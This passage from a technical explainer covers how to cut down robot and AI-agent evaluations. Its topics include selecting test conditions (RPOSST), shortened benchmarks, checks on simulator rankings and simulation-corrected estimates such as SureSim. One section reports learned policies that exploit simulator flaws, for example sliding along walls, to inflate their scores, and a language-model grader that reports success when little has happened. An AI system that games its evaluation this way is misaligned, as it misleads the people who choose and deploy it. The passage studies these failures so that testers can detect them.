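In each game they hid the results of 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies, built a short test from the rest, and measured its errors on the hidden policies. They repeated this with 100 random choices of which policies to hide, and weighted the opponents in four ways, ranging from equal weights to weights that emphasized the difficult ones. They compared RPOSST with five simpler methods, most of which give the chosen conditions equal weights. One minimizes the average error, and three guard against the worst policy, the worst weighting or both. The fifth adds conditions one at a time.

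With two test conditions, RPOSST was the best method or close to it in every game. Its advantage was largest on the 2017 poker data, where setting unequal weights helped most. In Racing Arrows, the method that guards against both the worst policy and the worst weighting did about as well with equal weights. Guarding against the worst policy usually helped more than guarding against the worst weighting. In another Racing Arrows experiment, the researchers built the test from only 20 of 500 policies and hid the rest, and RPOSST was still almost always among the best methods.

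In Gran Turismo, RPOSST cut the 46 opponents to two, choosing the same two in 90 of the 100 runs. One wins about half its races, so racing against it separates good policies from mediocre ones. The other is weaker, and separates the best policies, which nearly always beat it, from the worst, which don't. According to Morrill and colleagues, the three strongest drivers are the same whether judged against this pair or against all 46. These three are a built-in driver with an overpowered car and two trained policies. This comparison is the main evidence that the short test leads to the right choice, since the other results concern errors in scores.

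The method worked less well when the researchers changed the scoring to 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and −1 for both drivers if they collided. They left out the built-in drivers, which avoid collisions, leaving 43 opponents. All the methods then had larger errors, of similar size. A collision depends on how two particular drivers behave together, which may be why two opponents represent the other 41 poorly.

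### What the guarantee covers

RPOSST's guarantee covers the tuning policies, and it extends to a new policy only if that policy is a mixture of them. Suppose a new policy's success rate in every condition is the average of A's and C's, as it would be if the robot tossed a coin before each episode to choose between them. Its error on the short test is then the average of their errors, +2 and −2, which is zero. Any mixture's error is a weighted average of the tuning policies' errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The same reasoning applies to blends of the listed weightings.

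The guarantee doesn't limit the error in a policy's score if the policy isn't a mixture of the tuning policies. Suppose a new policy matches A on boxes and clutter but picks up only 20% of bags and bottles. Its true average is 50%, but it scores 77%, the same as A. Another policy that matches A on boxes and clutter but never drops a bag or a bottle would also score 77%, although its true average is 90%. Training is supposed to produce policies that are better than the existing ones, but a policy that beats every tuning policy in some condition can't be a mixture of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover the candidates a company most wants to find.

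The Gran Turismo experiment did not examine this problem closely. Its hidden policies were checkpoints chosen at random from the same run as the tuning policies, so most were similar to at least one tuning policy. A harder experiment would build the short test from early checkpoints and apply it to later ones, or to policies from a new run.

RPOSST also treats the table as exact. With 20 races per pairing, a measured win rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The program searches 1,035 pairs of opponents for the one with the smallest error in this noisy table, so the error it reports for the tuning policies is probably too low (the winner's curse). It chose the same pair in 90% of runs, but every run used the same table with different policies hidden, so new races might still lead it to choose another pair.

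Testing a new candidate adds more noise. A full test of 20 races against each of 46 opponents has 920 races and a standard error of at most 1.6 points. With only two opponents, the test has 40 races and the standard error can be as high as 7.9 points. The company should therefore use some of the races it saves to run more races against those two opponents.

### How much regret can an inaccurate score cause?

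Suppose that every candidate's score is within ε of its true performance. If π* is the best candidate and π̂ the one with the highest score, then

$$J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\hat J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat J(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\;\le\;J(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one holds because no candidate scores higher than π̂, so the regret is at most 2ε. It can be that large if the best candidate's score is too low by ε and a rival's is too high by ε. For boxes and clutter, ε is 2 points, so the regret is at most 4. Policy A is truly 5 points better than B, so the short test is certain to choose correctly among the three. When the weighting is uncertain, ε rises to 5.9 and the bound to nearly 12 points, which is too loose to guarantee a correct choice between A and B.

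The bound covers all sources of error, including chance variation in the new episodes. In the warehouse, the winner of a test with 50 random episodes per candidate has an average regret of about 3 points. Guaranteeing a regret that low would require all 20 scores to be within 1.5 points of their true values.

Errors that all the candidates share cause no regret. If e(π) is a candidate's score minus its true performance, the same argument gives

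$$\text{regret}\;\le\;e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*)$$

Bags and bottles, weighted equally, give the three policies scores of 70%, 65% and 45%. Each score is 5 points too low, so the ranking and the gaps are correct. RPOSST still selects boxes and clutter, because it minimizes the error in each score, not in the differences between scores. A company that only wants to know which policy is best could instead minimize the largest difference between any two policies' errors.

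### When the table pays for itself

With P tuning policies, C conditions and r episodes per entry, the table takes P × C × r episodes. Each new candidate then needs m × r episodes instead of C × r. The table has paid for itself after

$$\frac{P\,C}{C-m}$$

new candidates, which is slightly more than P if m is small. In Gran Turismo, each race fills two entries, one for each driver, so the table needed about 20,700 races. A short test saves 880 races per candidate, so the 24th new candidate repays the table. A studio that tests hundreds of checkpoints in a simulator can easily reach that number.

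The warehouse company would never run the full test on a real robot, so it should compare the short test with a test on randomly chosen conditions. Ten ideal conditions would save at most 17 episodes per candidate. A crude table, with five tuning policies and one episode per entry, takes 5,000 episodes, five times the whole budget. The company would need to test about 300 candidates to save that many episodes. A table that crude would also be too noisy to identify ideal conditions.

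Setup time can change whether a short list is worthwhile. Suppose arranging a condition takes as long as ten episodes, the five tuning policies share each arrangement, and new candidates arrive one at a time. Building the table then takes as long as 15,000 episodes. Testing a candidate takes as long as 737 episodes in 67 random conditions, or 150 in ten chosen ones, so the table saves time overall after 26 candidates, if the chosen conditions are as good as hoped. A short list could also be worthwhile when each condition needs a human opponent or a hired test track.

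### Conditions chosen because they are hard

Betten and colleagues choose conditions for a different purpose, which is to expose weaknesses that many policies share. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, takes a large collection of possible test cases and runs a group of m good policies on each. It gives a test case c the difficulty score

$$d(c)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all } m \text{ policies fail}\\[2pt] \dfrac{\text{number that fail}}{m} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

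The zero removes cases that may be impossible, such as a game position in which the player is about to lose whatever it does. Ordinary failure-finding tools produce many such positions. In Space Invaders, more than half of the positions that defeated one policy also defeated every other policy in the group.

To keep the test varied, the program sorts cases into a grid and keeps only the hardest one in each cell. One axis measures how differently the policies' games develop from the case's starting point, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action there. Neither axis uses knowledge of the particular game.

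The researchers trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games. They ranked the policies by return and assigned them alternately to a group for selecting cases and a group for evaluating the selection. A policy failed a case if its game ended within ten steps. They compared cases selected by 15 policies with cases that a single policy had failed. Selecting with 15 policies raised the failure rate of 20 other policies by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game, when the cases came from an existing failure-finding tool, and by 6 to 23 points when they came from a search already designed to find generally hard cases. Adding policies to the selecting group made the cases harder, but each one added less difficulty than the last, while the amount of testing grew in proportion to the number of policies.

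The grid also worked as intended in most games. In Asterix, the 2,500 hardest cases chosen without it had a failure rate of 95%, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. With the grid, passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. In Space Invaders, the grid raised the number of distinct situations met per test case from about 2 to about 31. In Breakout, the simplest of the games, that number fell slightly.

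A policy's failure rate on hard cases isn't an estimate of its failure rate in use. Suppose 2% of warehouse picks are hard. One policy fails 90% of the hard picks and 1% of the rest, so it fails 2.8% of all picks. Another fails 60% of the hard picks and 5% of the rest, so it fails 6.1% of all picks. A test made only of hard picks would favor the second policy, although it fails more than twice as often in use. To correct for this, the company would have to know how often each hard condition occurs and also test the ordinary ones. If a search program created the hard cases by altering game positions, nobody may know how often they occur in use, or whether they ever do. The company can therefore use a hard suite to find weaknesses during development, alongside the adversarial search for rare failures, but shouldn't use the suite's failure rate to forecast failures in use.

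### What exam designers know about difficulty

Very hard conditions are often bad for ranking too. Exam designers choose questions with *item response theory*, which predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly from the person's ability θ and two properties of the question:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta-\beta)}}$$

A larger β makes the question harder, and a larger α makes it better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is α²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. If two conditions have the same α, one that 1 in 15 policies passes gives only a quarter as much information as one that half of them pass. Yet among solvable cases, Betten and colleagues' formula scores those that only one policy passes highest.

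A study of AI agents supports the exam designers' rule. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analyzed eight collections of tasks such as fixing software and using websites. The agents combined language models with *scaffolds*, the surrounding programs that manage their tools and memory. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, and checked how well the ranking of new agents on these tasks matched their ranking on all tasks:

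| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Solved by 30–70% of earlier agents | 0.91 |
| The easiest | 0.89 |
| Equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Chosen one by one to predict scores best | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| The hardest | 0.64 |

On seven of the eight collections, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It failed on the eighth, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. Changing the scaffold also reduced the accuracy of rankings much less than that of predicted scores, so Ndzomga advises publishing only rankings from a shortened test. The rule needs results from 5 to 15 fully tested agents. On the six collections that have cost data and enough medium-difficulty tasks, the median costs of a full test add up to about $720 per agent, and the rule saves about $450 of that. If 10 to 15 agents were fully tested only to apply the rule, the savings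 would cover the cost of those tests after about 16 to 24 new agents.

For the warehouse, testing in conditions of medium difficulty could help more than RPOSST's precision. Across its 1,000 conditions, p(1 − p) averages 0.12, where p is the success rate in a condition. If the candidates differed only in one general ability, a true gap of 3 points over the whole pool would be about 6 points in conditions where p is near 0.5. The company could then tell two policies apart with roughly half as many episodes. It also wouldn't need a table, because it could choose these conditions from the incumbent's log, which already shows which items the incumbent drops about half the time.

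But policies often differ in more than one ability. One of the warehouse policies at the start was better with boxes and the other with soft bags, so no single θ describes both. In games, A may beat B and B beat C, while C beats A. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 language models on eight aspects of teamwork. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored highest on handling conflict and lowest on resisting pressure to do something unsafe. A test made only of medium-difficulty conditions can rank such candidates wrongly if most of those conditions test the same skill. RPOSST has an advantage here because it uses the whole pattern of results and doesn't assume a single ability.

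### Is careful selection better than a random sample?

Developers of language models have tried many ways to shorten their tests. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. Later comparisons found that a shortened test is much less reliable when the models being tested are better than the ones used to build it.

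Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method could see all the results of some older models but only 50 answers from each new one, and had to estimate the new model's full score. In one experiment, the researchers divided the models into old and new at random. In another, the old models were the worst half and the new ones the best 30%. The table shows the average error for some of the methods, in percentage points:

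| Method | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 typical questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 50 questions chosen with item response theory (*tinyBenchmarks*) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| 50 random questions, average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
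| 100 random questions, plain average | 3.3 | 3.1 |

For similar models, most of the improvement came from the regression, which uses the old models' results to predict the full score from answers to the 50 questions. Searching 10,000 sets for the best one added little. For better models, the regression's error was nearly three times that of a plain average. Only the corrected average, a form of the augmented weighting used in the refugee study, beat the plain average in both experiments, and its advantage with better models was small. Zhang and colleagues state that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every method. Their figures support this for better models but not for similar ones, where regression on 50 questions had a smaller error than a plain average of 100.

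Of the methods in this table, the weighted average of typical questions is the most similar to RPOSST, and it did slightly worse than random sampling in both experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because RPOSST chooses its conditions differently. But Morrill and colleagues did not include randomly selected conditions among their baselines, so their results don't show how much of RPOSST's accuracy a random pair of opponents would have matched.

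Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found more benefit in selecting questions. They pick questions that are closely related to the total score but not to each other, then apply a more flexible regression. This beat regression on random questions when they had results from at least 30 older models and answers were marked right or wrong. It did badly with very few older models, and with graded scores it was not consistently better than searching random sets. The method also tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models much better or worse than the old ones.

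How far a test can shrink depends on its tasks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest sets of tasks that would preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents that weren't used to choose the tasks. They needed only 50 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, but 52 of the 63 in OSWorld 2.0, where tasks are longer and harder. They warn that the sets may need checking again as agents improve.

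High rank correlations can also mislead, because a short test can put most agents in the right order and still swap the top two. Benchmarks like these compare agents whose success rates may differ by tens of points, whereas the warehouse candidates are all within 3 points of each other. Before the company relies on a short test, it should check whether the test picks a good policy from candidates that close together.

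A company without a table of results can choose conditions by their descriptions. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) tests a rule that repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. On time-series classification, where the descriptions captured relevant differences, the rule preserved model rankings better than random choice did. On recommender systems the advantage was small, probably because the available descriptions missed what makes one model better than another. The rule also tends to pick unusual cases, so the average over the chosen conditions must be weighted to represent the whole pool.

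The warehouse company has little reason to build a table on the real robot for its 20 candidates. It can group the pool by type of item and amount of clutter, draw conditions at random from each group in proportion to how often they occur, and test every candidate in the same conditions. Grouping makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, sharing conditions makes comparisons more accurate, and the scores stay unbiased even for a policy unlike any before it. A short fixed list is more useful for checking hundreds of checkpoints during training. The company should then treat the conditions on that list as selection data, replace them from time to time, and occasionally test a good new policy on a fresh random sample to check that the list still ranks it correctly.

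## Narrowing the list in simulators and learned world models

The warehouse company can also try its candidates in a simulator, which takes no robot time. A *physics simulator* calculates how objects move, using equations and 3D models that engineers built. A *learned world model*, like the models trained on logs, is a neural network that predicts what the robot's sensors or cameras will show after each action. With 10,000 simulated episodes per candidate, luck would shift a score by only about 0.4 points. The larger error comes from differences between the simulator and the warehouse, and running more episodes doesn't reduce it.

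### Getting the order right

If the simulated gripper is too slippery, and every policy's success rate is 25 percentage points lower than on the real robot, the ranking is still correct. A simulator can therefore be good enough to narrow the list even if it can't accurately predict success rates.

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement, and *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for building simulated scenes, explains why both are needed. *Pearson correlation* shows how close the policies lie to a straight line when their simulated success rates are plotted against their real ones. If policy i has real rate xᵢ and simulated rate yᵢ, and bars mark averages, it is

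$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation doesn't directly measure ranking mistakes, so researchers add the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real gap among them. The MMRV is the average of these gaps:

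$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j\right]$$

Here are three made-up policies and two simulators, with success rates in percent:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Simulator X reverses A and B, whose real success rates are 5 points apart. The largest real gap in a reversed pair is 5 points for A, 5 for B and zero for C, so the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 0.033. Simulator Y reverses every pair, so the largest gaps are 25, 20 and 25 points and the MMRV is 0.233. The correlations are 0.94 for X and −0.76 for Y. Simulator X looks excellent by both measures, but its scores are 20 to 30 points too low, and a company that relied on its ranking would deploy the second-best policy.

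Both measures also depend on how different the policies are. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model that put eight robot policies in exactly the right order, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average error of 2.8 points. But the policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and the reference was a physics simulator, not a real robot. Suppose a simulator makes errors of about this size in the warehouse, with a standard deviation e of 3.5 points, and that they differ from policy to policy. If the policies' true rates have a standard deviation s, the correlation is

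$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

That gives 0.985 for policies that differ as widely as 20 points, but only 0.65 for the warehouse candidates, where s is 3.

A correlation of 0.65 would still help. Simulator errors of 3.5 points are as large as the sampling error from about 130 real episodes per candidate. If the company deployed the candidate ranked first in simulation without any real test, that candidate's true success rate would average 83.6%, compared with 82.6% for the winner when the 1,000 real episodes are split among all 20 candidates. If the company instead tested the top five from simulation for 200 real episodes each, the winner would average a little over 84%. Testing five candidates picked at random the same way would give 82.5%, as calculated earlier.

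It is hard to tell whether the simulator is that good. To check how it ranks policies 3 points apart, the company would need to run the thousands of real trials it was using the simulator to avoid. In practice, it can check the simulator only on policies that are further apart than its candidates.

### Google DeepMind's video simulator

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared a learned world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The resulting model uses the current images from four cameras and the robot's next planned movements to predict the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats for 8 seconds. People then watched the videos and judged whether the robot had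 succeeded.

The team tested eight checkpoints of a policy that controls a two-armed robot, on five tasks such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typing errors or in Spanish. The world model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Its predicted success rates rose almost linearly with the real ones but were too low. If each checkpoint had one real trial per combination, the real success rates have standard errors of around 5 percentage points. The study therefore supports the model's ranking of clearly different checkpoints, but provides little evidence about checkpoints whose success rates are as close as those of the warehouse candidates.

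The team then tried scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image-editing model to change the photograph that starts each simulated episode, and built matching scenes in the laboratory to check the predictions. They added a colored cloth behind the task, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the checkpoint that did best in familiar scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real trials showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, although the predicted success rates were again too low.

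The team compared five checkpoints in these altered scenes and found strong correlations for backgrounds and distractions. The world model separated the checkpoints less well when they had to handle unfamiliar objects, because all five rarely succeeded. The videos still showed how the policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, it often reached for a familiar banana.

The world model simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Eight seconds is also too short for many tasks.

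### When the errors differ between policies

Predictions that are too low for every policy do little harm to the ranking, but many world models make errors that depend on how good the policy is. Models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to show failed attempts succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports this for a two-armed robot, where baseline models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps, mainly where the success rate was low. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two comparison models overestimated the weakest checkpoints most, which made the gaps between checkpoints look smaller than they were. Smaller gaps don't change the order by themselves, but they make it easier for an error specific to one policy to reverse it.

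The reverse error, underestimating good policies, can be worse for someone choosing a winner. *PrimeSim* also reports results for a publicly released world model, which underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. Their reference success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, but the model's estimates were about 67%, 69% and 67%. This put the best policy narrowly behind the second- and third-best, even though the correlation over all eight was 0.91.

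Scoring the videos automatically adds another source of error. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that a language model that can interpret images scored videos more leniently than people did, and sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. Automatic scoring worked well in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where GPT-5 scored the simulated episodes of six general-purpose robot policies. With 90 matched sessions per policy, the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.983 with real results and an MMRV of 0.002. However, this world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies didn't have to react to its predictions. A new candidate would have to react to them, and small errors in the predicted images could change its next actions.

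A simulator can also match the real success rate while producing different kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares the world model with the reference environment on how often each type of failure occurs and under which conditions a policy starts to fail. The warehouse company could make a similar check with the incumbent. If the real robot mostly drops bags and the simulated one mostly misses boxes, the simulator may rank the next candidates differently from real-world tests, even if the incumbent's success rate is the same in both.

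### Policies that exploit the simulator

A policy can earn a high simulator score by being good or by benefiting from the simulator's errors. Choosing the highest score favors both, which resembles the winner's curse with simulator errors in place of luck. Scores are especially suspect for policies trained in the same simulator, because training has already reinforced whatever raised the score over millions of episodes. Roboticists have long known about this problem. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces the term "reality gap" to a 2010 paper, which suggested that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models badly.

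*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation policies in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy made by scanning it. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Policies trained with large-scale reinforcement learning had learned to slide around obstacles in the simulator, taking shortcuts through places where no real robot could go. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. On a measure that also rewards short paths, the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

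After Kadian and colleagues changed a few of the simulator's settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. They chose settings that gave a high correlation for these nine policies, so the correlation for new policies would probably be somewhat lower, but the improvement is still large. They could find the problem only because they had run the policies on a real robot.

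Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mathematical account of part of the problem. Engineers rarely know physical properties such as friction exactly, so they can draw n plausible sets of values, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and train on the simulators these define. A policy's score is its average return over the n simulators, and its true performance J(π) is the average over all plausible values. The *simulation optimization bias* is

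$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\xi_i)\right]-\max_{\pi}J(\pi)\;\ge\;0$$

This is the global winner's curse again, with simulators drawn at random instead of episodes, and the inequality holds for the same reason. The bias shrinks as n grows, but running more episodes in the same n simulators does not change it.

Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its center and a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained with a single set of physical values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but 2 trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on many randomized simulators usually worked. The researchers also proposed training a candidate on more simulators until reference policies, trained on fresh sets of simulators, have only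 a small estimated advantage over it.

Because that rule uses no real trials, it can't detect an error that every simulator shares. If all of them let the robot slide along walls, randomizing friction and mass won't help. The refugee study had the same problem with errors that two models shared.

Making the simulator more accurate doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside 33 learned simulators and tested them in a separate physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. One of these simulators predicted the robot's next state in the test physics more accurately than a published simulator that did produce walking policies. Singh also made 18 versions of the published simulator by training it briefly on new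 data. All 18 made more accurate predictions one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. In a secondary test, taking a policy already known to walk and running it inside each simulator ranked the simulators well. The whole study took place in simulation with one robot and one gait, but its results are a reason to judge a simulator by how known policies perform in it rather than by its prediction error.

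*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true order of at least two policies. The paper proves that, on large enough sets of policies, essentially every model is exploitable unless its ranking is perfect or empty. A list of 20 candidates is too small for this result to apply, so the simulator may well rank them correctly, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees it. Training searches a far larger set of policies than a tester does. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) accordingly treats deliberate attempts to exploit a world model as the strictest test of its reliability.

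This gives the warehouse company a strong reason to use simulators to pick finalists, not the winner. Suppose one candidate has learned to wedge items against a shelf that is unrealistically rigid in the simulator. It succeeds 95% of the time there and 70% of the time in reality. If the company trusts the simulator, it deploys this policy, and its success rate is about 15 points lower than with the best candidate. If it tests the top five on the real robot instead, the policy wastes one of the five places, but 200 episodes will easily reveal the problem. Watching a few simulated episodes of each finalist might reveal it sooner. Ranking candidates in a different simulator from the one they trained in also helps, as long as the two don't share the same flaw.

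### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Once the company has settled on a policy, it can combine many simulated episodes with a few real ones to estimate the success rate. *Prediction-powered inference* is a general statistical method for doing this. The tester draws test conditions at random from the deployment distribution and simulates the policy in all of them. In n of the conditions, again chosen at random, the tester also runs the real robot. Call the real result Y and the simulated result f. With N further simulated episodes, the estimate is

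$$\hat J=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulator average}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{average correction}}$$

The simulator average may be badly wrong, but the paired trials show by how much. On average, the first term equals the simulator's success rate, and the second equals the real rate minus the simulator's rate. The simulator's rate cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. Its standard error, for independent episodes, is

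$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ²_{Y−f} is the variance of the differences. More simulation reduces only the first term.

Suppose the company runs 50 paired trials and 1,000 further simulated episodes. The robot succeeds in 40 of the 50 conditions, or 80%, and the simulation succeeds in 36, or 72%. In the 1,000 further episodes the simulation succeeds 74% of the time. The estimate is 74 + (80 − 72), or 82%. It is higher than 80% because the simulator indicates that the 50 conditions were slightly harder than usual. How much this helps depends on whether the robot and the simulation succeed in the *same* conditions. The table shows two simulators with identical success rates:

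| Result of the 50 paired trials | Informative simulator | Uninformative simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 35 | 29 |
| Only the robot succeeds | 5 | 11 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Both fail | 9 | 3 |
| Correlation between the results | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 5.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Real trials that would be as accurate | 65 | 22 |

Fifty real trials alone give a standard error of 5.7 points. The informative simulator therefore saves 15 trials out of 65, while the uninformative one makes the estimate much worse than using no simulator. If the real and simulated results have the same variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), so the method saves trials only when r is above one half. Here r is the correlation between one policy's real and simulated results on individual conditions, not the correlation between policies'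 average scores. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting which boxes the robot will drop.

The company can reduce the risk by multiplying every simulated result in the formula by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and when λ is zero it is the average of the real results. With the informative simulator, a λ of 0.6 would cut the standard error to 4.2 points, about the same as 92 real trials would give. But the best λ depends on the correlation, which the company has to estimate, and confidence intervals that don't account for that estimation can be too narrow.

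Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, built a system called SureSim on this method. They made 3D models of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each from one photograph. SureSim gives confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% interval for a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from real trials alone. The correlation was about 0.7, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than an equally narrow interval would have required without simulation. For a general-purpose policy with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%.

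Simulation saved no real trials when the same general-purpose policy started from three easier positions. The policy nearly always succeeded from these, with an average real score of 0.98. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and their differences had twice the variance of the real scores. The same could easily happen with the warehouse's finalists if they rarely fail, because there would be few failures for a simulator to predict.

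The method also requires the paired and the additional simulated conditions to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had too few real objects for this, so they took the additional simulated ones from a public collection and removed those unlike the real set. Where the correlation was 0.59, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, but the average real score was 0.825. These averages come from 100 resamplings of the data, so the differences are probably not due to chance. The additional objects were probably harder, so the estimate applies to a harder mix of objects than the one used in the real tests.

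*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far greater benefit. In three sets of 20 real trials, one policy's success rate varied between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. After correction with simulations, the standard deviation was 2.6 points, and the estimates were close to the 65% found in a larger real test. But the real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 paired trials, which gives a correlation of only about 0.3. With a correlation that low, the plain formula should do worse than real trials alone, and even the best λ would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%. The three corrected estimates therefore probably agreed so closely by luck.

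Some tests can't be paired, for instance when the simulated and real policies were trained separately. *X4Val* (2026) describes an alternative for a block-stacking robot. A small network learns to predict results by training on 5,000 simulated episodes, then adjusts to 100 real ones. Its predictions reduce the variance of the estimated real success rate.

### Weighting real trials by bets

In April 2026, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed using simulators to decide how much each real trial should count. Before each trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and the program places an imaginary bet on it:

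$$b_t=\min\left(1,\;\lambda\,\frac{|m_t-\tau_{t-1}|}{v_t}\right)$$

Here m and v are the mean and variance that the simulators jointly predict, τ is the current estimate, and λ is a caution factor. The new estimate is the average of all real results so far, weighted by the bets. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets. If the imaginary wealth keeps growing, the simulators are probably useful, because without an advantage the chance of ending with 20 times the starting wealth is at most 5%.

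The estimate can be biased, and Mahboob and colleagues prove that it is more accurate than an ordinary average only if it reduces variance by more than its squared bias. They tested the method on a small robot arm that moves a bucket to a target, using sets of simple probability distributions in place of a physical simulator. Most sets gave smaller errors than the ordinary average after up to 30 trials, but a deliberately skewed set did not help. This is weak evidence, because the 90 test runs were overlapping stretches of the same 119 real trials, which were also used to calculate the "true" value.

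It is also unclear why the method should work when trials are independent. Each result then has the same variance before it happens, which is normally a reason to weight all trials equally. The gain seems to come from the bets shrinking once the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction. That would help when the prediction is close to the truth and hurt otherwise, as the skewed set suggests. The practical version has no guarantee of accuracy yet, so SureSim is the safer choice for a company that needs a confidence interval.

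### One fixed policy, not the best of many

SureSim and the betting method both estimate the performance of a single policy that the tester chose before seeing the real results. If the company instead ran 50 paired trials for each of its 20 candidates and picked the one with the highest estimate, the winner's curse would apply again. With a standard error of 5.0 points, the winner's estimate would be too high by 7.9 points on average, compared with 9.3 points without simulation. A 90% confidence interval for each candidate wouldn't prevent this, because the candidate with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have an interval that is too high. To avoid this bias, the company can either choose a policy first and then apply these methods to it with fresh paired trials, or correct the winner's estimate for having been selected from 20 candidates.

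## Dividing real trials among the finalists and deciding when to stop

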